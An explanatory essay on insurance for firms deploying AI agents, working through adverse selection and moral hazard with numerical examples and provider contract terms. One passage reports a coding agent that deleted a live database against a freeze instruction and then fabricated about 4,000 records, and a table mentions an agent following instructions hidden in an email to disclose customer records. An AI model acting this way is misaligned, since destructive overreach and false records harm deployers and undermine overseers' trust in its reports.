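# Insuring organisations that deploy large AI models: do adverse selection and moral hazard make cover unworkable without audits?

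## What is being insured, and what can the insurer not see?

Many companies now run parts of their business on large AI models. These programs are trained on very large amounts of text and other data, and can answer questions, write code and operate other software. When one fails, the company may lose money or owe money to someone who was harmed. An insurer takes on part of that risk in return for a premium, a price set in advance for a fixed period, usually a year. To set the premium, the insurer needs some idea of how likely a loss is and how large it could be. But it has few past AI claims to work from, and it sees little of what each customer does to prevent a loss.

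Economists have long argued that insurance markets can work badly when buyers know more than the insurer. Adverse selection means that riskier buyers are more likely to buy cover at a given price, because they know something about their risk that the insurer does not. Moral hazard means that insured buyers take less care, because the insurer bears part of the loss and cannot see how careful they are. If these effects are strong enough, insurers might be unable to sell workable cover for AI until an independent auditor has inspected each system. The strength of the effects depends a good deal on what the insurer is covering and what it cannot see.

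### A travel company and its agent

A travel company that sells flights and hotel rooms online might buy access to a large model from the company that built it, the model provider, and use it to run a customer-service agent. An agent can take actions as well as answer questions, and this one can look up bookings, change them and issue refunds with little human supervision. The travel company is the deployer, the organisation that uses the model in its own operations or products.

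The simplest thing that can go wrong is a false answer. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, booking a flight after a grandmother's death, read on Air Canada's chatbot that passengers could claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Another page of the airline's website ruled out claims made after travel. Air Canada refused the refund and argued that it was not liable for the chatbot's answer. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the tribunal member called this "a remarkable submission" and ordered the airline to pay CAD 812.02, including CAD 650.88 in damages. The case is decent evidence about who pays for a chatbot's mistakes, but we can infer little from it about how today's models fail, because the airline gave no information about what kind of chatbot it was running.

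An agent that can act has more ways to cause a loss. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) lists a case in which a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database after an instruction to freeze all changes, then fabricated about 4,000 records. If the travel company's agent deleted its bookings, the company would suffer a first-party loss, meaning damage to its own systems, data or income. Moffatt's claim concerned liability, where someone else is harmed and the company has to pay.

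A company like this probably holds several insurance policies already, but none of them neatly covers the agent. Cyber insurance covers hacking, data breaches and some outages. Professional liability insurance, also called errors and omissions, covers financial harm to clients from faulty services. General liability insurance mainly covers injury to people and damage to property.

| What the agent does | Policy that might pay | Likely point of dispute |
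|---|---|---|
| Offers refunds that the company does not give | Professional liability | Whether a chat reply is a professional service |
| Follows instructions hidden in an email and discloses customers' records | Cyber | Whether this is unauthorised access to a computer system |
| Gives wrong safety advice, and a traveller falls ill | General liability | Whether the policy has an AI exclusion |
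| Deletes the bookings database with no attacker involved | Cyber | Whether the policy requires an attack |

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attributes the problem to causation. The same AI loss can be classed as a cyber incident, a technology error, professional negligence or a crime, depending on which link in the causal chain one looks at, and each classification leads to a different policy. One of the paper's examples is the dispute over hidden instructions, a technique known as prompt injection.

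Silent cover is cover for AI losses under a policy that does not mention AI and was not priced for it. Affirmative cover expressly includes AI losses. Trout and colleagues estimate that, as of March 2026, over 90 per cent of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in silent cover. This estimate can only be rough, because insurers have mostly not recorded which of their customers use agents. Some insurers now explicitly exclude AI, which settles the dispute in the table's last column and leaves the travel company with the loss.

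### What goes into a premium

Underwriting is the work of deciding whom to insure, on what terms and at what price. The price has to cover the insurer's expected losses, its expenses, the capital it holds against bad years, and some profit. A simplified calculation with invented figures shows how these add up to the price.

Suppose 1,000 similar companies each have a 2 per cent chance of a $500,000 loss in a given year, independently of one another.

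- The expected loss is 0.02 × $500,000 = $10,000 per company.
- Commissions, administration and claims handling add, say, $4,000.
- The insurer expects 20 claims but could easily get 28. The standard deviation of the number of claims is √(1,000 × 0.02 × 0.98), or about 4.4, which is $2.2 million. A buffer of three standard deviations comes to $6.6 million, or $6,600 per policy. If investors want 10 per cent a year for tying up that money, capital costs $660 per policy.
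- A profit margin of $1,000 brings the premium to about $15,660.

The loss ratio, meaning claims paid and reserved as a share of premiums earned, would then average about 64 per cent.

Now suppose the same $10,000 expected loss comes from a 0.1 per cent chance of a $10 million loss. The standard deviation rises to about $10 million, the buffer to $30 million, the cost of capital to $3,000 per policy and the premium to $18,000. Trout and colleagues worry that losses from AI agents are moving towards this pattern. They think incidents are becoming rarer per unit of use while the worst incidents become more expensive, though they concede that the data on the falling rate are too noisy for strong conclusions.

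The insurer's share of a loss also depends on the policy's limit and retention. The limit is the most the insurer will pay. The retention is the part of a loss that the policyholder bears, through a deductible or a percentage share. If the travel company has a $400,000 loss, a $50,000 deductible and a $250,000 limit above it, the insurer pays $250,000. The company pays the first $50,000 and the last $100,000.

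### Why the loss stays with the deployer

Standard contracts mostly prevent the travel company from passing its losses on to the company that built the model. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, neither side's liability can exceed the fees the customer paid in the previous twelve months, and neither side owes anything for indirect losses such as lost profits. OpenAI's services agreement of May 2025 set the same twelve-month cap but, unlike Anthropic's terms, made an exception for gross negligence and wilful misconduct. ConductAtlas, a site that archives companies' terms, recorded the cap again in the OpenAI agreement dated January 1, 2026, and had found no change to it by late October. ConductAtlas also records a cap of twelve months' fees for Google's Gemini API.

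Suppose the travel company pays $60,000 a year for its model, and the agent offers 2,000 customers refunds averaging $400 that the company then has to honour. The company loses $800,000 and can recover at most $60,000. It may not recover even that, because it would first have to show that the provider was at fault. Anthropic supplies outputs "as is", without any warranty that they are accurate, and leaves the customer to judge whether they suit the purpose and where a human should review them. OpenAI makes the customer solely responsible for how it uses outputs.

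The main exception is intellectual property. Both providers promise an indemnity: they will defend the customer and pay the damages if a third party claims that the service or its outputs infringe a copyright or similar right. The twelve-month cap does not apply to this indemnity, but other conditions do. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on November 13, the indemnity does not cover outputs if the customer ignored or switched off OpenAI's safety features, or used the output in combination with other companies' products. Read literally, the condition about combinations could exclude many customer-service agents, since their purpose is to connect a model to the deployer's own software.

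*The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists what these indemnities exclude, including bodily injury, discrimination, defamation, fraud and regulatory penalties. These are roughly the losses a deployer would want to insure against.

Liability can also pass from the provider to the deployer. A contract between the two does not bind an injured traveller, who may sue the provider directly. But under OpenAI's 2025 agreement, the customer must indemnify OpenAI against claims related to the customer's applications, and the cap does not limit that duty. If a traveller sues OpenAI over the travel company's agent, the travel company may have to pay for both defences. Anthropic's customers indemnify it more narrowly, for claims about the data they supply and about uses that break its rules.

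These are standard terms, and a large customer may get better ones. CSIS doubts that size helps much. It reports, without giving figures, that because there are so few providers, even large deployers accept terms they would refuse from any other kind of vendor.

### What nobody knows, and what only the deployer knows

Insurers can lack information about AI risk in two ways, which have different consequences and are often confused. Information scarcity means nobody, buyer or insurer, has enough data to estimate the risk well. Information asymmetry means the buyer knows something relevant to the risk that the insurer does not.

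Neither the travel company nor its insurer knows how often a wrong answer from an agent leads to a lawsuit, or what courts will award in five years' time. This scarcity of information makes the insurer cautious, and probably leads it to add a margin for uncertainty, but it gives the buyer no advantage. The company does know whether its agent can issue refunds alone or only draft them for an employee, how many conversations staff check, how many near misses they caught last month, and whether somebody turned off a filter because customers complained. Adverse selection depends on this asymmetry between company and insurer, because a company can only exploit private information if it has some.

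Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, calls the usual complaint about missing loss data "distracting and misleading". Every new risk starts without a claims history, he argues, and testers can cheaply attack a live AI system to see how it fails, which nobody could do with an early nuclear power plant. He thinks the better-founded worry is that the technology changes so fast that gaps in knowledge between insurers and policyholders persist. Trout, who is also the lead author of *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up in this market, so he has an interest in the risk being insurable. Even so, his distinction between missing loss data and persistent knowledge gaps seems right.

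CSIS treats information asymmetry as the most basic failure. It cites a mid-2025 survey of 144 participants in the Lloyd's of London market, whose organisers wrote that "insurers are remote to insureds' use of AI" and that underwriters collect little data about it. Insurers lack some of this information only because they haven't asked for it. A questionnaire could ask whether a customer runs an AI agent, for example, but it cannot establish whether the answers are true or whether the safeguards work.

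CSIS also counts a model's training data among the things the insured knows. This is doubtful for a company that bought its model. The provider knows how it trained the model and what it changed in the latest version, but often neither the deployer nor the insurer does. The deployer may also know little about its own system. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which only one business in five reported a mature approach to governing autonomous agents. A company that has never tested its agent has less private knowledge to exploit than the theory assumes, although it can still know that the agent is untested.

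An independent audit could close some of these gaps, depending on what the auditors examine. A model audit tests the model as the provider sells it, for instance how often it invents facts or obeys malicious instructions. A deployment audit tests the system that the travel company runs, including its instructions, its access to bookings and payments, its filters and its human checks. Trout and colleagues describe two voice agents that both handle financial advice and look alike from outside. If one has robust output filtering and appropriate human oversight and the other has neither, the second carries far more risk. A model audit would miss that difference if both ran on the same model.

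The same goes for the independent audit reports that OpenAI's 2025 agreement lets customers request. They evaluate OpenAI's own security controls, so an insurer would learn nothing from them about who can approve a refund at the travel company. An unaudited deployment, then, is an AI system that no independent party has tested in the form the deployer runs, though the model inside it may well have been thoroughly audited.

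### Three senses of "unworkable"

The claim that cover for such deployments is unworkable can mean at least three things, and evidence for one may not support another.

*Collapse* means that the insurer cannot sell cover at any price without making a loss. Any premium high enough to pay the claims drives away too many of the buyers needed to fund them. This is the most dramatic sense, and it is famous from economic theory.

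*Blunt pricing* means that cover sells, but its price doesn't depend on how safe the company is. Suppose that half of the 1,000 companies above are careful, with an expected loss of $5,000 each, and half are careless, with $15,000. The average is still $10,000. If everybody stays, the insurer can charge them all about $15,660 and do well. But a careful company then pays more than three times its expected loss and gets no discount for adding a filter or another human check. Trout points out that cyber insurance has been profitable overall with rough measures such as company size and sector, and that premiums which rise with the amount of AI a company uses would still discourage reckless growth. Such a market works for the insurer, but is more disappointing for anyone hoping that insurance will make AI safer.

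*Thin cover* means that limits and exclusions leave most of the exposure uninsured. CSIS reports that specialist AI products top out at $25–50 million per policyholder. That might be plenty for the travel company, if the exclusions are narrow, but it might not be enough for a hospital group or a bank. Cover can also be thin for reasons unrelated to what the insurer can't see. Insurers worry about accumulation risk, the chance that one cause produces losses at many policyholders at once. If thousands of customers ran their agents on the same model, an insurer that knew every customer's safeguards perfectly would still have reason to keep its limits low.

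## When does hidden risk drive safe buyers out of the market?

The idea that hidden information can empty a market comes from *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970), a paper about used cars. People who have owned a car for a while know whether it is any good, but buyers cannot tell, so good and bad cars sell for the same price. Owners of good cars find that price too low and keep them, which leaves the cars on sale worse than average. Buyers allow for this and offer less, and then the owners of fairly good cars withdraw too.

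In Akerlof's numerical version, car quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at its quality and a buyer values it at one and a half times its quality, so both would gain from the sale of any car. But at a price p, only owners of cars with quality below p will sell. The average car on offer has quality p/2, which is worth 0.75p to a buyer, less than the price. This holds at every price, so no cars are sold.

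In insurance, the buyer has the private knowledge. Akerlof's example was Americans over 65, who had great difficulty buying medical insurance. Insurers could have charged them more, but he argued that each price rise would drive out the safest remaining applicants and leave those who were surer of needing the cover. Economists call it unravelling when this continues until few or no buyers are left.

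Akerlof's evidence for this was mixed. In a 1956 survey, 63 per cent of people aged 45 to 54 had hospital insurance, against 31 per cent of those over 65. But among men over 65, those with insurance had average medical expenses of $70 and those without had $80. If healthy people had been dropping cover while the sick kept it, the insured should have spent more. Akerlof suspected that insurers were wary of older applicants, which seems to explain these figures better.

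### Three groups of deployers

Suppose deployers want cover for a $10 million loss. They fall into three groups of equal size, whose yearly chances of loss are 1, 3 and 8 per cent. Each deployer knows which group it is in, but the insurer does not. To keep the arithmetic simple, the insurer has no expenses and makes no profit.

Most deployers would pay more than their expected loss for cover, because a $10 million bill could ruin them. How much more they would pay determines whether the safe ones stay in the market.

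| Group | Expected loss | Pays up to, at 1.3 times | Pays up to, at 2 times | Pays up to, at 4 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safest (1%) | $100,000 | $130,000 | $200,000 | $400,000 |
| Middle (3%) | $300,000 | $390,000 | $600,000 | $1,200,000 |
| Riskiest (8%) | $800,000 | $1,040,000 | $1,600,000 | $3,200,000 |

If every deployer buys cover, the insurer breaks even by charging the average expected loss, $400,000. If deployers will pay at most 1.3 times their own expected loss, the two safer groups leave. The middle group would pay up to $390,000, only $10,000 less than the premium. The insurer is left with the riskiest group and has to charge $800,000, which that group accepts.

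If deployers will pay up to twice their expected loss, only the safest group leaves. The price then rises to $550,000, the average expected loss of the other two groups, and stops there because the middle group will pay up to $600,000. All three groups stay only if deployers will pay at least four times their expected loss.

At 1.5 times, the market unravels in stages. The middle group would pay up to $450,000, so it accepts the first price. But the safest group leaves, which raises the price to $550,000, and then the middle group leaves too.

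Even at 1.3 times, this market hasn't collapsed. A third of deployers can still buy cover at a fair price for their risk. The other two-thirds go without, although each would pay more than the cost of insuring it. In the sceptical essay *Insurance for AI*, Loeber writes that insuring AI applications "looks like a hotbed of adverse selection" and that markets with this problem eventually collapse. Loeber concedes in a footnote that the insurer might instead charge everyone far more, which is closer to what happens here.

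Einav and Finkelstein (2011), in *Selection in Insurance Markets*, state the general rule that competition pushes the price to the average cost of the people who buy, and safe buyers leave when that price exceeds what cover is worth to them. The outcome can be anything from full cover to none, depending on how much hidden risks differ and how much buyers dislike risk. Many health insurers base each year's price on the previous year's average cost, which they note can shrink a market step by step.

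Suppose the insurer must charge 40 per cent on top of expected losses to cover its expenses. If buyers will pay at most 1.3 times their expected losses, even the riskiest group now refuses, because cover costs $1.12 million and the group will pay only $1.04 million. Hidden information isn't the cause, because even if the insurer knew everyone's group, it would have to charge the safest deployers $140,000, and they would pay only $130,000. So an absence of buyers is weak evidence of adverse selection unless we know what it costs to sell the policy.

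Giving the insurer a little more information can also drive safe buyers out. In an example from Einav and Finkelstein, 10 per cent of people cost 20 to insure and would pay 30, another 60 per cent cost 5 and would pay 20, and the remaining 30 per cent cost 4 and would pay 7.5. At a single price of 6.2, everyone buys. Suppose instead that the middle group are all women, the others are all men, and the insurer can charge the sexes different prices. The women then pay 5. The men cost 8 on average, which is more than the cheapest group to insure would pay, so that group drops out. An insurer that learned one fact about its deployers, such as their sector, could in principle drive out some safe ones in the same way.

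### Sorting buyers by how much cover they choose

Akerlof's market has one product and one price, but an insurer can sell different amounts of cover at different rates and see who picks what. Rothschild and Stiglitz (1976), in *Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets*, worked out what happens when insurers compete this way. Risky buyers care most about full cover, so an insurer can offer a low rate on a small policy without attracting them.

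Here is a menu for the three groups, assuming they will pay up to 1.3 times the expected payout on any amount of cover.

| Cover | Premium | Who chooses it |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $800,000 | Riskiest group |
| $3.24 million | $97,200 | Middle group |
| $1 million | $10,000 | Safest group |

Each premium equals the expected payout to the group that chooses the policy, so the insurer breaks even on all three policies. The riskiest deployers value full cover at $1.04 million and pay $800,000 for it, a gain of $240,000. The middle policy has a much better rate, but it is worth only $336,960 to them, and they would gain $239,760 after the premium. This is $240 less than they gain from full cover, so they keep full cover. If the insurer raised the middle policy's limit to $3.3 million at the same rate, they would switch, and the insurer would lose money on that policy.

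Nobody has left this market, but hidden risk alone has limited the safest deployers to insuring a tenth of their loss at their own rate. Rothschild and Stiglitz stress that safe buyers' loss of cover is pure waste, because the risky buyers are no better off than if the safe ones did not exist.

The model also implies that full cover stays on sale to anyone who will pay the highest rate, which can be tested. If insurers refuse large limits even to deployers who offer that rate, they must have some reason other than hidden risk.

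When few buyers are risky, competition between insurers offering menus may never settle on a stable set of policies. If there were no middle group and only 2 per cent of deployers were in the riskiest one, the menu would offer the safest group about $2.5 million of cover. A rival could sell everyone full cover for $114,000 and break even, and the safe deployers would prefer that. But another rival could then offer $9.9 million of cover for $112,000. The safe deployers would switch to save $2,000, but the risky ones would stay because the extra $100,000 of cover is worth $10,400 to them, leaving the first rival with customers who cost $800,000 each.

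Rothschild and Stiglitz could not find a simple intuitive explanation for this result, and it may depend on how they set up the model. Stiglitz, Yun and Kosenko later let buyers and insurers choose what to disclose, and found that a stable outcome always exists, in which everybody buys the same basic policy and the risky buyers secretly add a second one. The original menu works only if insurers can prevent buyers from secretly adding policies, since a risky deployer could otherwise buy ten of the $1 million policies.

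### When no policy can make money

Long-term care insurance pays for nursing homes and similar care. Insurers in the United States refuse to sell it to people with certain conditions, such as a past stroke, yet fewer than a quarter of those they would refuse enter a nursing home within five years. Hendren (2013), in *Private Information and Insurance Rejections*, asked why insurers don't charge these people more instead. He argued that people in this group know so much about their own chances of needing care that any policy, or menu of policies, would attract too many of the worst risks.

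His condition compares two numbers for each buyer. One is how much more the buyer values a dollar after a loss than a dollar without one, which measures what a first small slice of cover is worth. The other is the markup the buyer faces if the policy also has to pay for everyone riskier. If p is the buyer's own chance of loss, and q is the average chance for that buyer and everyone riskier, the markup is

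[q / (1 − q)] ÷ [p / (1 − p)].

No insurer can sell any cover if, for every buyer, this number is at least as large as the first. For the safest group of deployers, p is 1 per cent and q is 4 per cent, so the number is about 4.1. For the middle group, q is 5.5 per cent and the number is about 1.9. These are close to the thresholds in the simple example, which were 4 for the safest group and 1.83 for the middle group. For the riskiest group, p and q are both 8 per cent, so the number is exactly 1, which means no markup. Those deployers can always buy cover, because nobody is riskier than they are.

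The market therefore collapses completely only if some further condition holds, for example that some buyers are almost certain to have a loss, so that there is always a riskier buyer. If chances of loss ranged evenly from 0 to 100 per cent, no one could trade unless buyers accepted a markup of at least 100 per cent.

Hendren thinks it more realistic to assume that a policy costs money to set up and has to attract a minimum share of the market. If our insurer needed more than a third of all deployers to make an AI policy worth offering, selling only to the riskiest group would not be enough, and at 1.3 times it would sell nothing.

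Hendren tested the theory with a survey that asked older Americans how likely they were to enter a nursing home, become unable to work, or die within some period. He compared their answers with what happened, after allowing for what an insurer could have seen. People whom insurers would refuse knew substantially more about their own risk than insurers could have seen. He estimated that, for any market to exist, these people would have had to accept markups of 82 per cent for long-term care, 66 per cent for disability and 42 per cent for life insurance. The estimated markups for people whom insurers accept were smaller and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

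The exact percentages depend on assumptions about how survey answers relate to beliefs, but the pattern is more convincing because it appears in three different markets. It is also a reason to look at whom insurers reject, since hidden information may lead insurers to turn away whole classes of customer while the customers they accept look ordinary.

### When deployers do not know either

Suppose instead that no deployer knows which of the three groups it is in. Each then expects to lose $400,000 a year and will pay up to 1.3 times that, or $520,000, for cover. The insurer charges $400,000 and everyone buys. It could add $119,000 to allow for its own uncertainty without losing any buyers.

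The risks are as unequal as before, and the insurer knows no more about any customer, but safe deployers stay in the market because they do not know they are safe. Scarce data is therefore not the same as adverse selection, because it gives no deployer a reason to leave before the others. Akerlof made the same point about cars, arguing that trade continues if both sides have the same estimate of each car's quality, even an uncertain one.

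*Modeling and pricing cybersecurity insurance with information asymmetry* (Hu, Ren and Zhang, 2026) builds this distinction into three versions of a cyber insurance model. In the first, neither the insurer nor the policyholder ever knows whether the policyholder is high-risk. In the second, the policyholder finds out after signing, and in the third, it knows before signing. Adverse selection arises only in the third. In the second, what the policyholder learns affects how much it then spends on security.

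With annual policies, the insurer and the deployer might be equally ignorant of the risk for only a year. A deployer that learns in March that its agent keeps making mistakes can use that knowledge when it renews in January.

Safe buyers may leave even if deployers know little about their own risk. Suppose each deployer gets a hint about its risk group, perhaps from its own near misses. Half the hints are correct and half are random, and nobody can tell which kind they have. Deployers with a "safest" hint expect to lose $250,000, those with a "middle" hint $350,000, and those with a "riskiest" hint $600,000. If each will pay up to 1.3 times its expected loss, those with a "safest" hint will pay at most $325,000, so they refuse the $400,000 price. The price then rises to $475,000, which is more than the $455,000 that those with a "middle" hint will pay, so they leave too and only those with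 a "riskiest" hint remain. Everybody would stay if only a quarter of the hints were correct, but deployers start to leave once that share passes about 31 per cent.

Rothschild and Stiglitz admit that they made a "bald assumption" that buyers know their own risk, but they show that their results still hold if people know only which group they belong to and that group's average risk. In their example, drinkers know that drinking causes accidents but not how much it affects them personally. The results can hold even if everybody believes they have the same risk, provided the safer buyers want insurance less. So a deployer that knows only that it never tested its agent may know enough for these results to apply. How much real deployers know about their own risk is a separate, empirical question.

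Adverse selection also requires buyers to use what they know better than the insurer uses its statistics. Siegelman (2004), in *Adverse Selection in Insurance Markets*, doubts that people usually manage this. He cites a review of 136 comparisons between simple statistical models and experts, who typically had more information. The models predicted better in 47 per cent of the comparisons, the experts did better in 6 per cent, and the two did about equally well in the other 47 per cent. In a survey of American drivers, 46.3 per cent placed themselves among the safest fifth. The market also cannot start to unravel unless safe buyers react to higher prices, and Siegelman reports that buyers of life insurance respond only weakly to changes in price or in their own risk.

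He concludes that adverse selection is possible but that its threat is exaggerated. One of the stronger counterexamples he cites is Alma Cohen's study of car insurance, in which people who chose a low deductible cost the insurer roughly 20 per cent more in claims. He treats it as an outlier. Hendren's later results offer another explanation for why many studies found no adverse selection. Those studies looked at people who held insurance, but insurers had never allowed the people with the most private information to buy it. The absence of adverse selection among existing customers therefore seems to be weak evidence that insurers could safely sell to everyone. But Hendren's results don't show that low-risk customers leave ordinary insurance whenever prices rise.

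Loeber asks too much of insurers when he says they must judge the risk better than their customers do. Adverse selection does not arise if insurers and customers know equally little about the risk. An insurer with claims from thousands of deployers might even know more than any one of them. It could then exploit that advantage, which Nieuwesteeg, Visscher and de Waard call reverse adverse selection in *The Law & Economics of Cyber Insurance Contracts*.

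### Cautious firms that want more cover

In all the examples above, the riskiest deployers would pay the most for cover. But a firm that worries about losses may test its agent carefully, have people oversee it and also buy insurance, while a reckless firm does none of this. If cautious firms are keener to buy, the insurer gets lower-risk customers than average. Economists call this advantageous selection.

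de Meza and Webb (2001), in *Advantageous Selection in Insurance Markets*, show that it can lead to too much insurance. To see how, suppose that cautious deployers have an expected loss of $100,000 and will pay up to $200,000 for cover. Reckless ones have an expected loss of $150,000 but will pay only $165,000. The groups are equally large, and each policy costs $30,000 to administer. If everybody buys, the break-even price is $155,000, and the reckless firms accept it. Yet insuring them costs $180,000 each, more than the cover is worth to them. The cautious firms pay the difference.

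De Meza and Webb propose a tax. In this example, a tax of $36,000 per policy would be enough to make the reckless firms leave, and the cautious ones would pay $166,000, including the tax. If the government divided the revenue equally among all the firms, each would receive $18,000, and every firm would gain. The cautious firms would pay a net $148,000 instead of $155,000, and the reckless ones would have $18,000 in cash instead of a policy that left them only $10,000 better off. The result depends on administrative costs, because without them, insuring the reckless firms would cost less than they are willing to pay, and the tax would have no waste to remove.

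If the price rises in such a market, the reckless firms leave first and the average risk falls, so the market does not unravel. The outcome depends on which firms are most eager to buy, and these need not be the riskiest. *Private Information and Insurance Rejections: A Comment* (Attar, Mariotti and Salanié, 2017) restates Hendren's condition in terms of eagerness to buy. An insurer can enter profitably only if some buyer would pay more than the average cost of covering that buyer and everyone at least as eager.

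However, safe firms must be very cautious to want cover more than much riskier firms do. In the three-group example, the riskiest deployers have eight times the expected loss of the safest. If the riskiest would pay only their expected loss for cover, the safest would have to be willing to pay more than eight times theirs to want it more. Advantageous selection is more plausible when the hidden differences in risk are modest, or when reckless firms have so few assets that a large loss would bankrupt them anyway and they see little point in insuring against it.

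The evidence comes from households. Einav and Finkelstein cite a study of long-term care insurance in which more cautious people were more likely to hold a policy and less likely to enter a nursing home. Hendren disputes that explanation. Using the same survey questions, he finds that only people insurers would have refused had useful private information, so the refusals may explain why the customers were low-risk. A study of private top-up insurance for older Americans on Medicare found another mechanism: people with higher cognitive ability bought more cover and had lower medical costs.

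Loeber notices the same ambiguity in AI. An insurer cannot tell from the application alone whether a company that has run every available test and still wants insurance is an excellent customer or knows something the insurer does not.

### What a market needs in order to unravel

Hidden risk drives out safe deployers only when several conditions hold together:

1. **Different risks at one price.** Deployers that the insurer charges the same rate have very different expected losses. If they are nearly alike, the safe ones lose little by staying.
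2. **Knowledge before purchase.** Deployers have some idea of their own risk when they buy or renew. A rough idea can be enough, but a mere lack of data on both sides is not.
3. **Freedom and willingness to act on it.** Safe deployers drop or reduce their cover when the price is too high for them. They may not, if a client or lender requires insurance or if nobody reconsiders the policy at renewal.
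4. **No cheap way for the insurer to find out.** Questions, tests and past claims fail to reveal the differences, or the insurer fails to price on them. A menu of limits may separate the groups, but then safe deployers stay with little cover.
5. **A small margin above expected loss.** Safe deployers will not pay enough extra to carry the riskier ones. In the example, the safest would have had to pay four times their expected loss.
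6. **Riskier deployers at least as eager to buy.** If cautious firms want cover more, a price rise removes the bad risks first.

The market loses all its buyers only if some deployers are almost certain to suffer a loss, or if the policy costs too much to run for the few who remain.

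## What happens to safety spending once a firm is insured?

The deployers in the three-group market knew their risk but could not change it. Most real deployers can reduce theirs by paying people to review an agent's decisions, capping the refunds it may issue, or testing each new version before customers use it. These measures cost money, and insurance changes who benefits from them.

Unlike adverse selection, moral hazard can arise even when nobody has private knowledge at the time of purchase. *Optimal Insurance Contracts under Moral Hazard* (Parra and Winter, 2023) describes a basic model in which the buyer and the insurer have the same information when they sign the contract. The buyer then decides how careful to be, and the insurer cannot see that decision. The buyer need not be dishonest, only aware that it pays for precautions while the insurer pays for insured losses.

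### A safeguard that costs $100,000 a year

Suppose a deployer has a 5 per cent chance each year of owing other people $10 million for harm its AI agent causes. A safeguard, such as a team that checks the agent's riskier actions, costs $100,000 a year and cuts the chance to 2 per cent. The expected annual loss falls from $500,000 to $200,000. An uninsured deployer that could pay the whole $10 million buys the safeguard, because the $300,000 reduction exceeds the $100,000 cost.

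Now suppose an insurer offers full cover at the same premium with or without the safeguard. The deployer would still pay $100,000 for the safeguard, but the insurer would get the $300,000 saving in expected losses, so the deployer skips the safeguard. An insurer that foresees this has to charge $500,000 to break even.

The deployer would have been better off paying $300,000 in total for the safeguard and a $200,000 premium. But once it had paid the lower premium, it would have no reason to keep paying for the safeguard. The insurer knows this, so it does not offer that price.

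| Deployer's situation | What the safeguard saves it | Buys the safeguard? |
|---|---|---|
| Uninsured, able to pay $10 million | $300,000 | Yes |
| Full cover, flat premium | $0 | No |
| Bears 20% of the loss, flat premium | $60,000 | No |
| Bears 40% of the loss, flat premium | $120,000 | Yes |
| Full cover, $150,000 discount for a verified safeguard | $150,000 | Yes |
| Uninsured, with only $1 million to lose | $30,000 | No |

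*On Moral Hazard and Insurance* (Shavell, 1979) treats insurers that can observe a buyer's care separately from those that cannot. An insurer that cannot observe care can still leave part of the loss with the buyer. Suppose a $100,000 safeguard reduces the chance of a $10 million loss by 3 percentage points. If the deployer bears a share s of the loss, the safeguard saves it an expected 0.03 × s × $10 million, or $300,000 × s. This covers the cost of the safeguard only if s is at least one third.

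A deployer that bears 30 per cent of the loss would save $90,000 in expected losses by buying the safeguard. That is less than the safeguard costs, so the deployer skips it and the insurer must charge $350,000 to cover the other $7 million. If the deployer bears one third, the safeguard just pays for itself, and the remaining $6.67 million of cover costs about $133,000. Giving up about $333,000 of cover cuts the premium by about $217,000. A deployer that dislikes risk would buy the safeguard even if it bore a slightly smaller share.

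Shavell gives a smaller example with the same proportions in *On the Social Function and the Regulation of Liability Insurance*. A $1,000 precaution cuts the chance of a $100,000 liability from 10 to 7 per cent. With $60,000 of cover, the buyer takes the precaution and pays a fair premium of $4,200. Full cover costs $10,000, because the buyer would take no precaution. If the buyer has $150,000 and values wealth at its square root, expected utility is 376.55 with partial cover, 374.16 with full cover and 374.48 with no insurance. This buyer would therefore rather go uninsured than pay $10,000 for full cover.

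When insurers cannot observe how careful a firm is, they tend to offer partial cover rather than none. Insured firms may still skip worthwhile precautions, because they sometimes prefer to buy more insurance than to bear enough risk to keep them careful.

### Deductibles, limits and losses that no policy covers

Whether the deployer keeps its third through a deductible, a percentage share or a low limit matters only when losses vary in size. If every loss were $10 million, the three would have the same effect. *Moral hazard and observability* (Holmstrom, 1979) showed that a deductible alone is best if care affects only how often accidents happen and the insurer is indifferent to risk. The size of a loss is then no evidence of how careful the buyer was, so there is no reason to make the buyer pay more for a large one.

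Parra and Winter report nearly the opposite when care affects only the size of a loss, finding that the insurer should then cover small losses in full and leave part of each large one with the buyer. A single policy has to cover firms that take either kind of care. A travel company that has staff check its AI agent's answers is mainly reducing the number of incidents, while one that caps refunds at $500 is reducing their size.

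The sizes of the deductible and the limit also affect a deployer's incentive to spend on safety. Suppose a $100,000 safeguard cuts the probability of a $10 million loss by three percentage points. If insurance covers everything above a $50,000 deductible, the safeguard saves the deployer only $1,500 in expected losses. If the policy instead pays at most $1 million, the deployer bears the other $9 million, and the safeguard saves it $270,000. Low limits frustrate buyers, but they preserve most of a solvent buyer's reason to be careful.

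Even full cover usually leaves some losses uninsured. If a serious incident would also cost the deployer $4 million in lost customers, which no policy covers, the safeguard saves the deployer $120,000, so it still buys the safeguard. Fully insured firms that stop caring about safety are probably rare, though they are a useful extreme case.

### When the insurer can see the safeguard

A fully insured firm still has reason to pay for the safeguard if the insurer can verify it and cuts the premium by more than $100,000. Competition between insurers would push the discount towards $300,000, the fall in expected claims. Shavell shows more generally that full insurance preserves the incentive to take every worthwhile precaution when premiums exactly reflect the level of care.

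Shavell notes that an insurer can check after a loss instead of before selling cover, and refuse to pay if the buyer did not take the agreed precautions. A deployer would then bear the whole $10 million loss if it skipped the safeguard, so it buys the safeguard. Among 1,000 deployers with safeguards, the insurer would expect about 20 losses a year and could investigate only those. However, deployers need to trust the insurer not to refuse claims over trivial lapses, and there have to be reliable records of what was running on the day of the loss.

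Even imperfect checks on a firm's care can be useful. Holmstrom proved that any signal, however noisy, can make both the insurer and the firm better off if it adds information about care beyond what the loss itself provides. *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach*, a later paper, credits the idea to both Holmstrom and Shavell and reports that economists regard it as the most robust result in the moral hazard literature.

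Holmstrom gives the example of a repairman whose pay depends on how long a machine runs. The machine may also fail because of a part he does not control. The contract improves if somebody checks which part failed and pays him more when that part was outside his control. An insurer could treat AI incidents similarly if it could tell from logs whether the loss was caused by a faulty update from the model provider or by the deployer switching off a filter.

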